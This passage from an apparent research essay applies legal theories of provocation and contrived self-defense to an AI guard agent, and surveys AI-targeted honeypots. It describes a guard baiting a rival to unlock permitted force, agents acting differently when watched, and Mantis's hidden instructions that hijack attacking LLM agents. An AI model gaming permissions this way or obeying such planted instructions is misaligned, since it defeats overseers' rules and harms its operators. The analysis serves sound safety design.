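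That standard would be less unusual than it sounds. Under the code, recklessness is enough when the definition of an offense doesn't specify a mental state. Robinson also questioned why a person who recklessly provokes a deadly attack should keep a full defense, though he proposed liability for a reckless killing instead of forfeiture of the defense.

The argument for requiring purpose is that people constantly do things they know might provoke someone. A recklessness standard covers all of that conduct unless the risk was justified, so it depends much more on what counts as a justified risk.

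Ferzan argues that negligence is not enough for forfeiture. If Andrew never noticed the dog, he should have looked, but his carelessness doesn't make the bite his responsibility in the same way. Someone who uses a racial slur without knowing what it means shouldn't lose the right to resist a violent attack. Ferzan also gives a traffic example. If Alice carelessly drives across the median and Bob has time to avoid her, he must do so. He wrongs her if he hits her anyway, which would not be true if negligence were enough for forfeiture.

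These are good reasons to let careless people keep their defense, but they are weaker for a program that its owner can design to be ignorant. A guard with no model of its rival can't appreciate the risk of an attack, but reward training can still teach it to take the slot. Under Ferzan's standard, its developers would have an incentive to leave that model out.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure allows a stricter approach, because its probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings may sincerely believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probability that someone who had read the warnings would assign. A rule for the guard could likewise use the probability of attack that its logs support, whether or not the guard ever calculated it. This amounts to a negligence standard, which seems the better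 choice for an AI. The probability should be estimated from tests across many episodes, since one surprising attack is weak evidence of what the guard or its developers should have expected.

Such a standard can go too far. Wisconsin's statute denied self-defense to anyone whose unlawful conduct was "likely to provoke" an attack and did provoke one. Robinson objected that someone who provoked an attack merely through carelessness could then be convicted of intentional homicide.

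### Reading intent from a trained policy

The option-removal test assumes that the guard adjusts when it loses its permission, but a guard that learned by trial and error may not. Ward and colleagues discuss a program that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put the coin right in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioral definition, it had never intended to get the coin. A program trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them.

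A guard whose exception was always on during training could be like the first program. If its designers then switched the exception off, it might keep taking the slot out of habit and pass the test, even though the exception had caused the habit. Without defensive force, the total reward for 100 training episodes in which the guard takes the slot would be 60 × (−50) − 100 = −3,100, against −250 for leaving it alone, so training would push the guard toward neutrality. Designers can therefore apply the test to training itself by training a second copy from scratch without the exception and comparing the two. A difference would show that the exception had produced the provocation, though it wouldn't prove that the guard had a "conscious object" in the code's sense.

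Retraining is expensive, and it would be easier to infer the answer from existing logs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved that this is often impossible, even assuming that the agent maximizes its expected utility, its internal model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment, and observers have complete data on those effects.

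In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. They ask which treatment it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. They constructed two internal models that fit all the observations equally well but favor opposite treatments for these patients, so watching the AI treat ordinary patients can't reveal which model it has.

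They also derived an exact condition under which observers can rule out a decision in changed circumstances. Roughly, this is easier if those circumstances were common in training. If the guard always had its exception in training, the quantity in the condition is −1, and it must be positive for observers to rule out any decision. The logs are then equally consistent with a guard that would stop provoking without the exception and one that wouldn't. If the guard learns that the rules on force have changed but not how, observers can't rule out any decision, however much data they have.

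The agent may also have learned a substitute for its intended objective; a guard, for instance, might have come to value holding slots for their own sake. Bellot and colleagues showed that observers can still draw some conclusions if they know how closely the substitute tracks the intended objective, but the range of possible behavior widens.

These results limit what observers can infer from behavior in one environment, but Bellot and colleagues found that data from several environments narrows the possibilities. Designers could run an experiment by switching the exception on and off at random during training and telling the guard each time which rule applies. If the guard takes the slot far more often when the exception is on, the permission explains the difference.

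Telling the guard that defensive force is unavailable might also suggest that someone is watching, which is the problem that appeared in the C-4 conversation. Some episodes should therefore include a decoy notice, in the same wording, that withdraws a permission unrelated to the rival. A guard that behaves better after either kind of notice is probably reacting to being watched, while one that stops taking the slot only when it loses defensive force was taking it for the sake of the attack.

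## Lawful provocation and bait

To find out why a guard provokes its rival, someone has to retrain the guard or run many controlled episodes. Checking whether the guard has intruded on anyone's body, property or systems takes much less work, and a boundary-constrained agent needs that check anyway. But many provocations involve no intrusion and would pass the check, such as Ray's joke, a truthful message that makes the rival look incompetent, or a server that the guard leaves looking unprotected.

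### Provocation without intrusion

Critch's formal account of boundaries helps explain why. It divides the world into an organism's interior, its environment and the boundary between them. Perceptions come in through one part of the boundary, which the environment mostly controls, and actions go out through the other, which the interior mostly controls. Critch then measures "infiltration", the influence that reaches the organism without passing through its perceptions. At each step it is

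I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

Here V is the interior, A the actions, P the perceptions and E the environment, and primes mark the next moment. The formula gives the mutual information between the environment now and the organism's interior and actions a moment later, given its current state. It equals zero if knowing more about the environment doesn't help predict what the organism will do next, once you know its state and perceptions.

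Ray's joke isn't infiltration, as secretly injecting Tom with a drug while he sleeps would be, because Tom hears the joke and then decides to throw a punch. Critch also treats crossing a boundary as harmless if it respects the other party's decision-making, as when two single-celled organisms both open up to exchange DNA. Ray leaves Tom's decision-making intact too, and relies on Tom to decide to punch.

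On Critch's account, some influences through perception are violations. A later post, which the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes, says an AI violates a person's boundary if it interferes with their perceptions in a way that leaves them less able to decide whether to correct it. By extension, Bertha's hoax letter and the guard's misleading memo probably count as violations. A truthful insult is harder to count as one, because a rule that covered it might also stop an AI from delivering bad news. So a guard that can anger its rival as easily with a truthful message as by taking a slot still has just as much to gain from provocation.

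### Can words make someone an aggressor?

American courts have disagreed about this. In *State v. Riley* (Washington Supreme Court, 1999), Johnny Riley, 26, had shot 15-year-old Gustavo Jaramillo and left him quadriplegic. Riley testified that he jokingly called Jaramillo a gang "wanna-be", that Jaramillo threatened to shoot him, and that he then drew his own gun and fired when Jaramillo reached for a pistol. Other witnesses said Jaramillo was lying on the ground when Riley shot him in the back of the neck.

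The trial judge told the jury that people can't claim self-defense if they created the need for it by an intentional act "reasonably likely to provoke a belligerent response". Riley argued that this instruction violated his right to free speech. All nine justices upheld his conviction because nobody disputed that he had drawn first. A six-justice majority also held that "words alone do not constitute sufficient provocation".

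The majority started from the usual reason aggressors lose their defense, which is that the victim's reply is lawful. Words alone don't give anyone a reasonable fear of serious injury, so a violent reply to them is unlawful, and the speaker may resist it. Otherwise, a person who insulted someone and was met with deadly force would have to choose between injury and a criminal conviction.

Justice Talmadge objected that the majority had confused two questions. Jaramillo had no right to answer a taunt with violence, but it doesn't follow that the person who taunted him may always claim self-defense. Talmadge imagined a white supremacist who goes to the funeral of a Black civil rights leader and shouts racial slurs without threatening anyone. When enraged mourners rush at him, he pulls out a hidden gun and kills several. Under the majority's rule, he wouldn't be the aggressor, because he provoked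 them only with words.

Ferzan agrees with Talmadge, and the objection seems right. The majority's argument shows why the speaker isn't an initial aggressor, but an intentional provoker also faces an unlawful attack and can still lose the defense.

Talmadge's second example is easier for a boundary rule. A man in Nazi uniform spray-paints swastikas on a synagogue's walls during a service, and someone gets hurt when worshippers try to push him out. Talmadge thought the majority would treat the painting as expression, but it also damages property, so a boundary check would flag it. The funeral case is harder, at least until someone with authority over the church tells the man to leave.

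The majority cited decisions from nine other states and Talmadge cited decisions from eight, with Missouri and Virginia on both lists. The lists conflict less than they seem to, because some of the majority's cases decided only that insults don't justify an assault. Justice Durham thought the court shouldn't have decided the point, since neither party had argued it.

Washington still follows this rule, and its pattern jury instruction, *WPIC 16.04 Aggressor*, has added an optional sentence stating that words alone are not enough to make someone an aggressor. According to the instruction's commentary, a trespass can make someone an aggressor because an owner may use reasonable force to expel a malicious trespasser.

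A words-alone exemption would be far too broad for an AI agent, which does almost everything on a network by sending messages. Some messages are commands that shut down machines, so a designer would at least have to exclude commands from the exemption. Even then, the guard could provoke its rival with any other kind of message.

### The bully at the door

If people lost the defense whenever they could foresee that their conduct would make somebody attack, others could control them by deciding, or at least announcing, what makes them angry. In one of Ferzan's cases, a bully tells a woman that he will shoot her if she leaves her house. She believes him, so she knows that by going out she may have to fight for her life. If that knowledge took away her defense, his threat would confine her at home, and making it more credible would weaken her right to resist him.

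A rival could do the same to the guard. Suppose the rival credibly announces a 60% chance that it will attack whenever the guard runs a certain task, and the guard loses its defense if it runs the task anyway. If the task is worth b, going ahead is worth b + 0.60 × (−50) = b − 30, while neutrality is worth 4. The rival could therefore stop any task worth less than 34 without ever attacking.

### Unlawful conduct or unjustifiable risk

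A rule has to cover the man at the funeral but still let the woman leave her house. It could count only unlawful provocations. One rule in the *Wisconsin Annotated Statutes Criminal Code* does this, with an exception for some attacks.

The other candidate is Ferzan's standard, which covers any conduct, lawful or not, by which someone knowingly runs an unjustified risk of attack. The table shows the result of applying each filter separately, assuming that everyone in it is aware of the risk.

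| Provoking act | Unlawful conduct | Unjustifiable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving home despite a bully's threat | Keeps the defense | Keeps the defense |
| Shouting slurs at a funeral | Keeps it, unless the shouting is an offense | Loses it |
| Painting swastikas in a synagogue | Loses it | Loses it |
| Ray's joke about Tom's brother | Keeps it | Loses it |
| Refusing to leave a segregated lunch counter | Loses it, if this is trespass | Keeps it, if the protest justifies the risk |
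| The guard taking an open slot to provoke the rival | Keeps it | Loses it |

The second filter gives better answers, but it is hard to apply because someone must decide what counts as "unjustifiable". Ferzan calls the question of when provocation is justified "incredibly complex" and doesn't offer a formula. The unlawful-conduct filter is cruder, but people can look up the law before they act, and a program can check conduct against a list.

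A designer could try to decide whether an act is justified by comparing its ordinary benefit with the extra harm it risks. The 100 that the guard gains by disabling the rival shouldn't count as a benefit, since that gain is the reason for the rule. The original guard then has no benefit to weigh against the risk. The backup guard, which gains 60 from running its backup in the contested slot, has a net benefit of 59. If H is the harm to the rival from being disabled, the expected extra harm is 0.55 × (20 + H), so running the backup there is justified when H is below about 87. If another machine would do just as well, using the contested slot isn't justified.

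But this calculation would again reward bullying. A rival with 200 to lose could stop the backup by threatening to attack over it, because the rival's own losses would count against the guard. The rule would have to discount harm that the respondent could avoid by behaving lawfully, and it isn't clear by how much.

Ferzan draws on both sides of a dispute about this between the philosophers R. A. Duff and Michael Moore. Duff thinks that what other people will do is often none of our business. A doctor who prescribes contraceptives needn't consider whether they will make underage sex easier, but someone who acts in order to encourage it has made it their business. Moore replies that we may risk our own safety but not other people's. For example, you may jog across Central Park at night, but not send somebody else across it to buy you cigarettes.

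Moore's point counts against the guard because a guard that provokes an attack puts its owner's servers at risk, whereas the woman in the bully case risks her own life.

### *Death Wish* and entrapment

Unlike the provocations discussed so far, bait works without giving the respondent a grievance. In the 1974 film *Death Wish*, muggers kill the wife of Charles Bronson's character and badly injure his daughter. He then walks the streets and rides the subway at night, looking like an easy victim, and kills the people who try to rob him.

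Taken separately, the acts of Bronson's character are hard to fault. He may ride the subway at night, and he may defend himself from a deadly attack. It also isn't always wrong to seek out a situation that makes an act permissible. Ferzan gives the example of a woman who becomes an ambulance driver because she wants to speed through red lights lawfully. So the character could say that he was planning only justified killings.

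Ferzan answers with a comparison to entrapment, in which police induce someone to commit a crime and then prosecute them for it. The person who took the bait may be fully to blame, but entrapment still troubles us because the police changed that person's "circumstantial luck", meaning the situations a person happens to face. Most people would probably do something terrible in the wrong situation, and they stay decent partly by avoiding such situations. An officer who wears down someone who would never have bought drugs changes that person's luck much more than an officer who poses as a marijuana dealer, because the dealer's customer would have bought from someone else.

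The police at least have authority to investigate crime. A private citizen who sets up a test to judge and punish those who fail it has taken over the state's job, and Ferzan argues that this makes the risk unjustified from the start. The same applies to Elise, who strongly suspects that Fred is a rapist. She arranges to be alone with him, brings a gun and raises subjects she knows will enrage him, so that she can shoot him when he attacks. Ferzan would reconsider these cases in a society without a working legal system. *Entrapment Through the Lens of the Actio Libera in Causa* (2013), an essay in the same journal, draws a similar parallel but concludes that the parallel resolves neither problem.

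The argument is weaker against people who set a test and leave the judgment to others. A shopkeeper who leaves a marked banknote on the counter to find out which employee is stealing, then hands the evidence to the police, isn't a vigilante, though the test may be unpleasant.

The guard in our example isn't a vigilante either, since it wants the rival's machines, not justice. It is more like the hired gunman in the Western *Shane*, another of Ferzan's examples. To help his employer drive farmers off their land, the gunman insults the South until a farmer goes for his gun, then shoots him. We can condemn that without a theory of vigilantism. The theory matters more for a well-meaning guard that baits other programs to find out which are dangerous and disables those that take the bait. The network's owner might be glad to have those programs gone, but whether to disable them is the owner's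 decision.

### Offering an opportunity or giving a reason

Ferzan argues that bait, like an insult, gives the other party a reason to act, so it can't be excused on the ground that it only offers an opportunity. If police leave a wallet on a bench, a passerby has a reason to take it that didn't exist a minute earlier.

The guard example supports this. If an unprotected-looking server raises the chance of attack as much as an insult does and has the same downsides for the guard, the two are equally valuable to the guard, and the measure of causation is the same for both.

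A more useful distinction is between moving attacks and adding them. Suppose the rival attacks some machine on the network in 60% of episodes, but normally picks the guard's servers in only 5%. Bait that draws all of those attacks to the guard's servers doesn't increase the total. But an insult that provokes a rival into attacking in 60% of episodes, when it would otherwise attack in only 5%, adds 55 attacks per 100 episodes. Marijuana buyers are like the first rival, because they would have bought the drug anyway.

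This difference doesn't match the one between opportunities and reasons. An insult gives a reason to attack, but it can simply redirect a program that was already looking for a target. A wallet on a bench is only an opportunity, but it can tempt someone who has never stolen anything. Ferzan doubts that we can work out what a person would have done in other circumstances. This is easier with programs, because an experimenter can switch the bait on and off at random and count attacks across the whole network.

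Bait can be wrong even if it only diverts attacks from other targets. The muggers in *Death Wish* would probably have robbed somebody else that night, but that doesn't give Bronson's character the authority to execute them. The guard's incentive also stays the same when attacks are only diverted, because it depends only on attacks against the guard's own servers.

### Mantis

Computer security has used bait for decades in honeypots, fake systems meant to attract intruders. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a honeypot built for attackers that are AI agents. Mantis runs decoy services with obvious security flaws alongside the real ones. When an agent exploits a decoy, Mantis hides instructions in the reply that a human wouldn't see but the agent's language model will read.

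In the passive mode, the instructions send the agent into an endless maze of fake folders, which wastes its time and its operator's money. In the active mode, they trick the agent into giving the defender control of the machine it runs on. The defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to get into the attacker's network.

Pasquini and colleagues tested both modes against agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on three beginner-level practice targets. They report that Mantis achieved its aim about 95.5% of the time and cut the attackers' success rate to below 5%. The counts they give for each setup add up to a slightly weaker result, with Mantis succeeding in 224 of 240 runs (93%) and the attackers in 15 (6%). The effect was large by either measure, since attackers succeeded in 58 of 60 runs against undefended targets. The active mode worked in 117 of 120 runs and the maze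 in 107, partly because the active mode has to fool an agent only once, while the maze has to keep it inside.

Mantis waits until the agent has exploited a decoy before responding, partly to confirm that the agent is hostile. This resembles the rule that force may be used only in response to an actual attack. But for one of the decoys, logging in to a file server anonymously counts as exploitation. A harmless program could easily do that, since people have long used anonymous logins to share files with the public.

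Even against a real attacker, the active mode goes beyond stopping the attack. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) discusses a parallel in the law of war. There is a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes full control of an enemy missile in flight and uses it against the enemy. If it only deflects the missile, the state that fired it probably remains the attacker. The maze is more like deflection, while the active mode turns the attacker's agent against its operator.

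Two of Mantis's three authors have since moved to decoys that only identify the attacker. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes fake services that make an agent fill in forms before it receives what it came for. From the agent's answers and writing style, the researchers picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. They call strike-back designs, including Mantis's active mode, "not generally applicable" because such designs can count as hacking back. They also note that developers are training models to resist the kind of hidden instructions that Mantis depends on.

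### Decoys that detect and decoys that unlock force

Other decoys were built without a strike-back mode. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), published the same month as Mantis, describes a honeypot that monitors the internet for AI hacking agents. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application, where a working exploit doesn't harm the original.

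In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) measured what a decoy adds to ordinary security. A small model stole records from a test server in all 20 sessions when the server was leaking a real key. It failed in all 20 sessions when Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The fake key therefore prevented no more thefts than closing the leak did, but it let the system identify the intruder and cut off its access in 19 sessions.

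In a separate run, a legitimate AI agent also used the decoy key. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it chose the one that looked leaked, and the system cut it off. Ghifiardi concludes that using bait is strong but not conclusive evidence of hostility, and favors limited responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments. If using the decoy had authorized permanent force, the system would have destroyed a harmless program.

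Decoys create a further problem when a guard has a defensive exception, because they reduce the harm the guard suffers from being attacked. Without a decoy, the guard gains from provoking a rival only if disabling the rival is worth more than about 22, mostly because of the damage from the attack. If a decoy absorbs the whole attack, that damage is zero and the threshold drops to 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Even a 15-minute block could be worth that much to a guard that gets the rival's share of the machines in the meantime. A decoy that only raises an alarm can therefore still give the guard a reason to bait rivals, if the guard benefits from what happens after the alarm.

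The necessity requirement should rule out most force in defense of a decoy, since the attack endangers nothing of value. An attack on a decoy may be good evidence that the real servers are next, but it usually leaves time to block the intruder or call the administrator. The defensive exception could therefore exclude attacks on decoys altogether, but this would work only if someone other than the guard decides which servers are decoys and keeps the list. Otherwise, the guard could create a pretext for force by leaving a real server unprotected and waiting for an attack.

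## Losing the defense or answering for the earlier act

Suppose investigators prove that Ray told his joke so that he could break Tom's jaw. Under many American statutes he loses self-defense, and a court treats the blow as an ordinary assault. *Exculpation as Inculpation* (Christopher, 2017) describes this approach, *forfeiture*, as the law's usual one and connects it with the principle that a person who contrives a defense has "unclean hands". Christopher adds that most criminal law theorists disagree with forfeiture. They would let Ray keep his defense for the blow and punish him for the joke, which this section calls *liability for the earlier act*.

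A court would often convict Ray under either rule. The choice between them matters more when other people need the defensive act, when somebody else performs it, or when the fight gets much worse than Ray planned.

### A fire set to burn an enemy's farm

Robinson argues for keeping the defense with a story about a forest fire. A man who wants to burn his enemy's farm starts a fire that threatens a nearby town, so that burning the farm as a firebreak becomes the way to save the town. The fire spreads as he hoped, and he burns the farm.

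Taking away his defense might discourage the scheme, but if it doesn't, he has less reason to save the town once the fire is burning. It also lets the farm's owner lawfully stop him, and Robinson imagines an owner who cares more about his crop than about the townspeople's lives. Finally, a stranger who helps to light the same field acts lawfully while the man commits a crime, although they are doing the same thing. In Robinson's view, whether an act is justified depends on whether it benefits society, not on the person's past or present motives.

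Robinson therefore treats the burning of the farm as justified and bases the man's liability on his conduct at t1, when he started the forest fire. He intended the farm to burn, so he is guilty of intentionally destroying it, in addition to any offense he committed by starting the fire. He still has a strong reason to finish the firebreak, because he may also be liable for any deaths if the town burns.

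Robinson rejects the argument that the man is guilty only of an attempt because the harm he caused turned out to be justified. Accepting it, Robinson says, would give criminals an easy way to reduce their liability. The harm should also be judged from before the man lit the first fire, when nobody had any reason to burn the farm.

Liability then depends on what the person had in mind at t1. If the man knew only that there was a risk his fire would force somebody to burn the farm, he is guilty of recklessly destroying it. The same method helps when a provoked fight escalates. Suppose Ray plans to break Tom's jaw, but Tom pulls a knife and Ray kills him to save his own life. Under many of the statutes Robinson surveyed, Ray has no defense and is guilty of murder. Robinson would instead convict him of reckless homicide, if Ray knew when he told the joke that somebody might die. That seems fairer,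 because Ray never planned to kill anyone.

Robinson also found a gap in the Model Penal Code. Its rule on choosing the lesser of two evils limits the defense for people who created the emergency recklessly or negligently, but it doesn't mention people who created it on purpose. Read literally, the rule lets an arsonist keep the full defense, while a camper who starts a fire carelessly loses part of it.

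### The proposed statute

Robinson's draft statute has three parts:

1. Causing the circumstances that justify an act, or the conditions that excuse it, doesn't by itself bar the defense.
2. People are guilty of an offense if they cause those circumstances or conditions with the culpability that the offense requires, and they or someone else then performs the prohibited act.
3. People may have a justification or excuse for having caused the circumstances or conditions.

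The third part would help someone who started the forest fire only because a gunman forced him to.

Courts and legislatures had already used this structure in some cases. In a 1936 Massachusetts case, a sheriff forgot to write the name and time on a summons. When the man who received it didn't appear in court, the sheriff, unaware of the omission, arrested him. The court held that the arrest was lawful but that the sheriff was liable for the damage his careless paperwork had caused. Colorado treated perjury as murder if it was committed to bring about the execution of an innocent person. The crime was causing the execution, even though the execution itself would have been lawful.

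Finkelstein and Katz (2008), in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, raise a difficulty with tracing crimes to an earlier act. A man has himself shot from a cannon through the window of a jewelry store he intends to burgle. He enters the building involuntarily, since he can't steer in mid-air. He arranged the shot freely, but he wasn't entering a building then, so he never freely does what the definition of burglary requires. The problem affects offenses defined by a particular act, such as entering or driving, but not offenses defined by a result, such as killing, because a person can cause a death in many ways.

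The second part of Robinson's statute largely avoids this, because it doesn't require the person to perform the prohibited act at t1. An AI rule would need similar wording. The guard's constraint bans intrusion, and the guard intrudes only at t2, when the constraint's exception permits it. A rule that penalized only unpermitted intrusions would not apply to the guard's conduct at either time.

### What a jury would have to find out

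Robinson concedes that his statute would be hard to apply. In an ordinary case, jurors can infer a lot about intent from the act, since someone who aims a gun at a person and fires probably means to hit them. In Ray's case, they would have to work out what he was thinking about the later blow when he told the joke.

Intent to provoke an attack is easier to prove in some cases than in others. In one of Robinson's examples, a man writes to an acquaintance with a violent temper and falsely claims to have the acquaintance's stolen watch. The acquaintance attacks him to get it back, and the letter-writer kills him, as planned. There is hardly any innocent reason to send such a letter. In another example, a member of the Palestine Liberation Organization attends a public meeting of the Jewish Defense League, hoping to be attacked so that he can hurt the people there. Anyone may attend a public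 meeting, so his intent is much harder to prove. Robinson would hold both men liable if a prosecutor could prove their intent. He points out that intent often turns a lawful act into a crime, as when someone carries ordinary tools to commit a burglary.

Robinson considered several ways to help prosecutors. Courts could presume a culpable intent unless the defendant rebuts it, make the defendant disprove it once the state has produced some evidence of it, or lower the standard of proof. All three may conflict with U.S. Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s, which require the state to prove every element of an offense beyond a reasonable doubt. A legislature could avoid this problem by creating a separate offense and letting defendants prove their innocence as a defense, but Robinson thought jurors would find such an offense artificial and confusing. He predicted that American law on contrived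 defenses would remain "either unjust or unworkable".

Those decisions protect people on trial. A company that trains or scores its own guard program could presume that the program had sought any attack it benefited from, and drop the presumption only if controlled tests suggested otherwise. The company would sometimes be wrong, but a mistake would lead to some retraining rather than years in prison.

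### Taunts and feints

Alexander thinks contrived defenses pose no theoretical problem. If we judge people separately for each act, it isn't puzzling that an innocent act can follow a guilty one. In Alexander's clearest example, Molly wants to kill Sally, her cabin mate on a ship, but can't bring herself to stab her. So she stands across the cabin with a knife pointed outward and waits for the ship to pitch. When a swell throws her into Sally, Molly is no longer acting and isn't responsible for her movement. She is still a murderer, because she chose to stand there with the knife.

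This explains when to look for the crime but not what makes the earlier act a crime. Alexander and Robinson would both let the provoker keep the defense, but they can reach opposite results in cases about fights.

Alexander distinguishes taunts from feints. Suppose the gunman in *Shane* moves as if to draw his gun, so that the farmer draws to save his own life. The gunman has then deliberately endangered an innocent man, and is guilty of purposeful homicide if he kills the farmer. But if the gunman only taunts the farmer into a murderous attack, the farmer is to blame for it, and the gunman may shoot him in self-defense.

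Alexander isn't sure that the taunt is culpable. He compares the gunman with Paris, who walks through Central Park at night in her sexiest outfit, carrying a gun she will use on anyone who tries to rape her. Alexander thinks her walk may be unwise but isn't culpable. If she also hopes that someone will attack her, he thinks she is "perhaps" culpable, though less so than her attacker. By the same reasoning, Ray might go free after breaking Tom's jaw, whereas Robinson would convict him of intentionally injuring Tom.

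Bertha's hoax letter is a feint. Alexander holds her highly culpable for sending it and for never telling Ben it was a hoax. A rule limited to feints would cover a guard that tricks its rival into believing it is under attack, but not one that only annoys its rival.

### Can a plan be worse than its parts?

Alexander has a reason to hesitate, since Ray, like the vigilante in *Death Wish*, can say that he planned only lawful acts. Finkelstein and Katz examine a similar question about threats. On the view they call backward induction, a threat is permissible only if carrying it out would be. Ferzan observes that the same reasoning, applied to provocation, seems to permit the joke, because the blow it leads to is justified.

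Christopher asks how a lawful taunt, an intent to act lawfully and a lawful result can together amount to a crime.

Robinson's argument about the firebreak suggests one answer. Before Ray told the joke, nobody had any justification for breaking Tom's jaw, and Ray set out to create one. This answer is more convincing for the farm than for the jaw, because the farm's owner did nothing to bring about the fire, while Tom could have stayed in his seat.

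Christopher's solution is to treat Ray's plan as a conditional intention to injure Tom if Tom attacks. He argues that even with this change, liability for the earlier act would not cover contrivers who commit a wide variety of offenses, and that barring the defense is simpler and works better. Barring the defense does spare a court from having to treat a joke as a crime. But it brings back Robinson's problem, because the court would be punishing an act that the town needs.

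Finkelstein and Katz suggest judging the parts of a plan by the plan as a whole. Their first example is a person who threatens to kill anyone who steals his property. Killing a thief merely to protect property is normally wrong. But the threat may prevent the theft without anyone getting hurt, and threats work only if people believe them. On what they call the bootstrapping argument, the good plan can therefore make it permissible to carry out the threat. Ray's case is the reverse, because his blow looks permissible in isolation but is part of a bad plan, which makes it impermissible. Finkelstein and Katz draw on the German scholar Joachim Hruschka, who argued that besides the duty to obey the criminal law, people have a secondary duty not to create situations that would require them to break it.

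An earlier draft by Christopher (2011), *Permissible Parts in Impermissible Wholes & Impermissible Parts in Permissible Wholes*, gives a counterexample in which one killing belongs to both kinds of plan. A tells B, "I will kill you if you steal my property." A knows that this will probably deter B, but hopes it will provoke B into trying to kill A. B steals the property and attacks, and A kills B. The killing is permissible as the fulfilment of a deterrent threat but impermissible as a contrived defense. Christopher accepts that such cases are unusual.

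One reply is that A has only one plan, and his hope of killing B makes it a bad one. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on A's purpose, which brings back the problem of proving intent. The forest fire is a worse problem for this view, because the man burned the farm as part of a wicked plan. If a plan always determines whether its parts are justified, he should have let the town burn.

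### Why a fight differs from a fire

Robinson and Alexander both look for a single solution to all contrived defenses. Ferzan groups them with the legal scholar Marc DeGirolami and argues that all three approaches fail to explain provocation. She accepts the two-step method for fires, where a man who recklessly starts one should still burn the firebreak but bears some responsibility for having made it necessary.

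Ferzan thinks fights are different because self-defense isn't just a choice of the lesser evil. Starting a forest fire doesn't change what the man and the farm's owner owe each other, because neither of them has forfeited any rights. She argues that aggressors and provocateurs do change this relationship, but a provocateur changes only his own side of it, so Ray loses his right to resist without Tom gaining a right to attack.

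People often change their rights through their own acts, such as giving things away, letting others into their homes or abandoning property. Those acts are usually open and deliberate, however, and Ray doesn't agree to let Tom hit him. Ferzan's explanation is that Ray can't complain about a risk he wrongly created, much as a child who starts a playground fight gets little sympathy for a bruise.

Ferzan's example of Iago shows how narrow this loss is meant to be. In Shakespeare's play, Iago falsely tells Othello that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. Iago gave Othello a reason to kill and also played on his jealousy, which made him less able to think clearly. Because Iago had created the danger to Desdemona, he would have had a duty to stop Othello if he could, even if Iago himself would have been harmed. Ferzan compares this duty with the American rule for conspirators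 who change their minds. They have a defense only if they stop the planned crime as well as leave the group.

If Othello instead attacks Iago, as Iago intended, Alexander would let Iago use deadly force because the attack is murderous and neither justified nor excused. On Ferzan's account, Iago has lost the right to defend himself if he knew he was risking such an attack, although he would still have to fight Othello to save Desdemona's life.

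Desdemona did nothing to bring about the attack, so she keeps the protection she would have had without Iago's lies. Iago chose to create the danger he faces.

It is hard to decide how much protection a provoker should lose. Ferzan limits the loss to the degree of force that the provoker foresaw. If Ray provokes Tom expecting a punch and Tom pulls a knife, Ray may defend himself against the knife. Critics object that this limit depends too much on the provoker's predictions. A man who makes a mild joke to someone he knows to be murderous would have to let himself be killed, while a man who shouts vile abuse and expects only a shove would keep nearly all of his rights. The objection is strong, because the second man behaved worse. A limit based on the seriousness of the provocation would avoid this result, but someone would have to judge which insults are more serious than others.

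### Losing part of the defense

Both camps treat the defense as something a provoker either keeps or loses. Some legal systems reduce it instead.

Under one form of the American doctrine of *imperfect self-defense*, a person who provokes a fight and then has to kill to survive it is guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. Robinson calls this a common alternative to barring the defense, but he objects that it treats a negligent provoker like a reckless one and applies only to homicide. It wouldn't help Ray, for example, if he only broke Tom's jaw.

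German law goes further and adjusts what the provoker may do to his degree of fault. Someone who provokes an attack in order to injure the attacker generally can't claim self-defense, while someone who provokes it through lesser fault keeps a restricted right. He must get away if he can, and otherwise try to ward off the attack. He may strike back with full force only if neither is enough.

German scholars have also debated liability for the earlier act as *actio illicita in causa*. Finkelstein and Katz use the term for cases where people foresee the conditions of their defense but don't intend to create them. They also describe a "prepositioning theory" (*Vorverlegungstheorie*), which moves the relevant act back to an earlier time, t1, when the person still acted freely and with a guilty mind. They treat this theory as an argument for denying the defense, whereas Robinson uses much the same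 reasoning to keep the defense. Ferzan notes that Joachim Herrmann showed in 1986 that German law is too complicated to fit Robinson's single principle.

The German sequence would be fairly easy to program, because each step limits conduct at t2. It would also be useful for a guard that could block an intruder or move its files before using force. But it wouldn't restrain the guard in the running example, which has no milder response that works. Once that guard had checked that the first two steps were useless, it could go straight to the third.

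### The firebreak, the taunter and the protector

The approaches are easiest to compare on three cases. In the last, Iago lies so that he will have an excuse to kill Othello when Othello attacks Desdemona.

| Approach | Burning the farm to save the town | Ray hitting Tom after the joke | Iago killing Othello to save Desdemona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar every contrived defense | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |
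| Robinson | Justified, but guilty of intentionally causing the farm to burn | Justified, but guilty of intentionally causing the injury | Justified, but guilty of intentionally causing the death |
| Alexander | Justified, but culpable for starting the fire | Justified, and perhaps not culpable for the joke | Justified, but highly culpable for endangering Desdemona |
| Ferzan | Justified, but responsible for starting the fire | Not justified, because Ray lost the right | Required, because Iago created the danger |
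| Finkelstein and Katz, applied strictly | Not justified | Not justified | Not justified |

A blanket bar works badly in the first and third cases because it requires a person to let a town burn or an innocent woman die. Robinson and Alexander avoid that result, and so does Ferzan. They disagree mainly about Ray, whose blow protects only himself.

Alexander supports his answer with a hypothetical case. The taunted farmer is about to shoot the gunman, whose pistol has jammed, and an armed onlooker knows the whole plan. Alexander thinks the onlooker may shoot the farmer, because the farmer is more culpable than the gunman. He concludes that the gunman could have defended himself for the same reason.

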